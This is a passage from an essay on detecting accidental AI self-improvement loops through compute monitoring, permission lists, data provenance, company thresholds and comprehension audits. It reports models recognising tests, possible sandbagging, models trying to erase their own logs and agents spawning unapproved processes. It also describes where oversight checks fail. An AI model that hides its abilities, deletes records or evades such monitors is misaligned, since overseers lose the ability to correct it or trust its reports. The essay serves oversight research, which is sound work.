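
### Gains that nobody planned

Another sign is a gain that the planned changes don't explain. To find one, engineers have to predict the result beforehand and test the system on private questions that have never been in its training data. If the questions had leaked into that data, a higher score could look like a real improvement.

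Perplexity is a natural measure for such predictions because it is e raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 2.00 gives a perplexity of 7.39, and a loss of 1.99 gives 7.32. A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. An unplanned difference of this size between a run and its repeat may be noticeable.

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed perplexity, together with other tests, as an industry-wide basis for capability thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code.

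Perplexity can also fail to reveal an accidental loop. Because it is an average, it may barely change when a model improves at one narrow skill. It doesn't change at all if a loop improves only the tools and instructions around a fixed model, as the hyperagents did.

Results for each task would show both kinds of gain if the tests include the right task. Since a healthy run produces many sudden gains, it makes sense to focus on the skills a loop would need, such as editing training code and choosing experiments. METR's RE-Bench tests AI systems on self-contained research problems of this kind. In Transformer's article, METR's Charles Foster called it an "early warning sign", because a system can do well on it while still far from able to do real AI research.

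Such tests are less informative for a leading model, which already does much of this work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also notes that tests can quickly become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, had reached the top of all of Anthropic's hacking tests, so they could no longer register an improvement. The signal would be much clearer if a small program that had never written working training code suddenly began to, but people rarely test small programs this way.

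### Computing power and changes that nobody approved

A loop that spreads needs more machines. An organisation can detect this by comparing the computing power in use with the jobs that somebody approved, without understanding what the programs are doing. This also works for small experiments if they run on shared machines with good records. For example, it would have revealed the AI Scientist's multiplying processes.

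Suppose a program starts with a thousandth of a cluster, and an alarm goes off when it uses 1% without approval. By then its share has doubled a little more than three times, and it would take nearly seven more doublings to fill the whole cluster. Most false alarms would come from forgotten jobs, repeated restarts and experiments that turn out larger than planned. The alarm would not go off for a loop that stayed within its allocation. It also might not go off for one in a search like HQU, which is allowed to give its winners more computing power.

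A change to the training code with no human author is no longer a good reason for suspicion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now say AI writes at least 75% of their new code, so an alarm for code without a human author would go off constantly.

It would be more useful to record who requested each change, including changes to data and weights, and which approved job produced it. If every data file carried the name of the program that wrote it, a simple check could find files that came from the model now training on them. This would catch a wrong file path during the first round, before the model had become much better or worse. Companies that deliberately train on model output would have to list the permitted files, and any file they left off would cause a false alarm.

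Permissions can be checked even earlier. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep a list of the actions AI systems may take with different levels of human approval, and they count this among the easier measures to introduce. The list records only what people meant to allow, so someone would also have to compare it with what each agent's account can actually do. This comparison could reveal that an agent has access to its own training code before the agent makes any changes.

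The table arranges these signals roughly by how early they could appear.

| Signal | Earliest point | Common false alarms | Could it reveal an accident in a small run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent has permissions that nobody approved | before the first round | routine changes to settings | yes, if the checks include small projects |
| No approved job accounts for a change to code, data or weights | during the first round | badly documented experiments | yes, with the same condition |
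| A sudden gain on a single task | after the first gain | ordinary learning | yes, if the tests include that task |
| An overall gain larger than predicted | after a broad gain | leaked questions, scoring faults, poor predictions | only if someone made a prediction |
| Computing use beyond the approved jobs | when the loop spreads | forgotten or restarted jobs | yes, unless the loop stays within its allocation |
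| Improvements that speed up | after roughly one doubling | steep one-off gains | only if someone tracks successive improvements |

The earliest signals don't show whether a loop will accelerate, or even whether it will improve anything. The signal in the last row is the best evidence of acceleration, but it appears latest. Early signals could therefore trigger a brief automatic pause or a quick look by a person. A decision to abandon an experiment could wait for stronger evidence if the doubling time was long enough.

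### Measures of automated research

Published proposals for measuring the automation of AI research mostly address slower and more deliberate change than an accidental loop. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, computing's share of research spending, and the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A company or government could use these to see that AI is taking over more of the research. But if a loop doubled capability every two weeks, capability would double 26 times between yearly measurements.

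Two of the proposals could help with accidents. Chan and colleagues suggest experiments in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage research and records how often the company's oversight catches it. A similar drill could plant a harmless unapproved data file, or an artificial jump in one test score, and time how long staff take to notice and respond. The company could then measure T and R instead of guessing them. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of the experiments as only low to moderate because they would have to closely resemble the company's real research systems.

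They also propose that companies regularly review defects in AI-generated work and compare them by how much oversight the work received. If companies also recorded how long each defect went unnoticed, they would learn their typical detection lags, including those for small faults that they find quickly and never publish. These reviews take more effort than any other oversight measure in the proposal.

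Bodkin and colleagues observe that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures on automation, but neither has proposed a value at which these would trigger limits. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research and development also doesn't show whether the people supervising that work understand it. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

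Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits". Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could.

An audit might well uncover a wrong file path, because auditors would expect researchers to understand thoroughly how the code behaves. They wouldn't expect an explanation of the root causes of a model's behaviour, which researchers often can't give, so an unexplained jump in ability might pass. Auditors would also examine only a sample. If an accident affected one of 1,000 pieces of work and they examined 20, they would have a 2% chance of choosing the affected one.

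### Self-improvement thresholds at AI companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI then requires stronger security.

The Critical threshold is for fully automated AI research. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 (two earlier OpenAI models) in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

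The LessWrong post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* argues that both Critical tests come too late. If "several months" means six, then at five times the 2024 pace, two and a half years' worth of progress would happen before the second test applied (the post puts it at roughly three years). The wait also counts towards T. A loop that doubled capability every two weeks would double it about 13 times in six months.

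The post's other main criticism is that the tests are hard to apply. OpenAI doesn't define how to tell when two improvements are equally large, and even one of the best-measured trends, the pace of progress in training algorithms, is uncertain by a factor of about three. According to the post, Anthropic used a twofold speed-up where OpenAI uses a fivefold one. The twofold threshold would apply sooner, but it is still based on a company's overall progress.

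The post suggests a simpler rule of halting when METR's time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body making the decision. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need to do it. This rule would be easier to check, but it too would apply to leading models after somebody had tested them. A researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues said that making any such red line more concrete tends to separate it from the abstract risk that people are worried about.

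OpenAI's framework covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold, including some agents that only its own staff use. Its examples include incremental updates and distilled models (models trained to imitate others) whose capabilities increase unexpectedly, which is close to the accidental case. But somebody has to notice the increase before the framework can apply, and nobody would have assessed a small overnight experiment as a deployment. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so these rules may change.

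### More output than people can read

An obvious objection to any plan that depends on people noticing something is that they would have too much to read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI agents, each writing about 1,000 tokens a second, would produce nearly a trillion tokens a day. If 1,000 researchers did nothing but read for 40 hours a week at 250 words a minute, they would read about 100 million words a day. The agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's AI computing power, which has been doubling every seven months, the ratio would reach about a million to one after four years.

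The estimate assumes that the agents work almost continuously and have enough computing power for their experiments. Even if it is ten times too high, the researchers could read only a thousandth of the output. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were already producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

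Most of the signals in the table don't require anyone to read this output, because programs can compare permissions, count processes and calculate test scores. But people still have to investigate the alarms. If each of the 10,000 agents finishes ten tasks a day and the staff can investigate 200 alarms a day, the false-alarm rate has to stay below 0.2% per task. A rate of 2%, which would be respectable for an error detector, would produce 2,000 false alarms a day.

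A small experiment avoids this difficulty because one person could often read its main results in a few minutes. People usually miss a signal in such an experiment because nobody looks until the next morning.

### Systems that recognise tests or hide their gains

A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it. Lermen collects evidence that current models often recognise tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. When researchers examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview during tests, they found signs that it recognised the test in 29% of transcripts, although it said so in only about 1%.

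A model that recognises a test won't necessarily hide its abilities. Lermen also cites a Google DeepMind study that concluded that the leading models of 2025 did not yet show worrying levels of stealth or awareness of their situation. But if a model did hide its abilities, a flat test score would no longer be evidence that it had not improved. OpenAI's framework calls such hiding "sandbagging" and says the company should either find a way to draw out the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper limit for it.

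A system can deliberately hide its progress only if it knows people are watching and can predict what they will notice. A program that evolves game-playing networks can do neither when it makes its first lucky change, so it should not be able to fake its early test results. Concealment is a more serious concern if the loop starts in a large language model, which may already have these skills.

Records kept outside the system, such as its computing use and permissions, don't depend on its honesty, but they are reliable only if it can't alter them. OpenAI has already found models trying to erase their own message logs. People also can't count on seeing clumsy attempts at concealment first, because a system that expects to be caught has a reason not to try. Its first serious attempt might therefore succeed. T + R has to be short enough for people to act before the system can hide its progress,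 and it might gain that ability well before it becomes dangerous in other ways.
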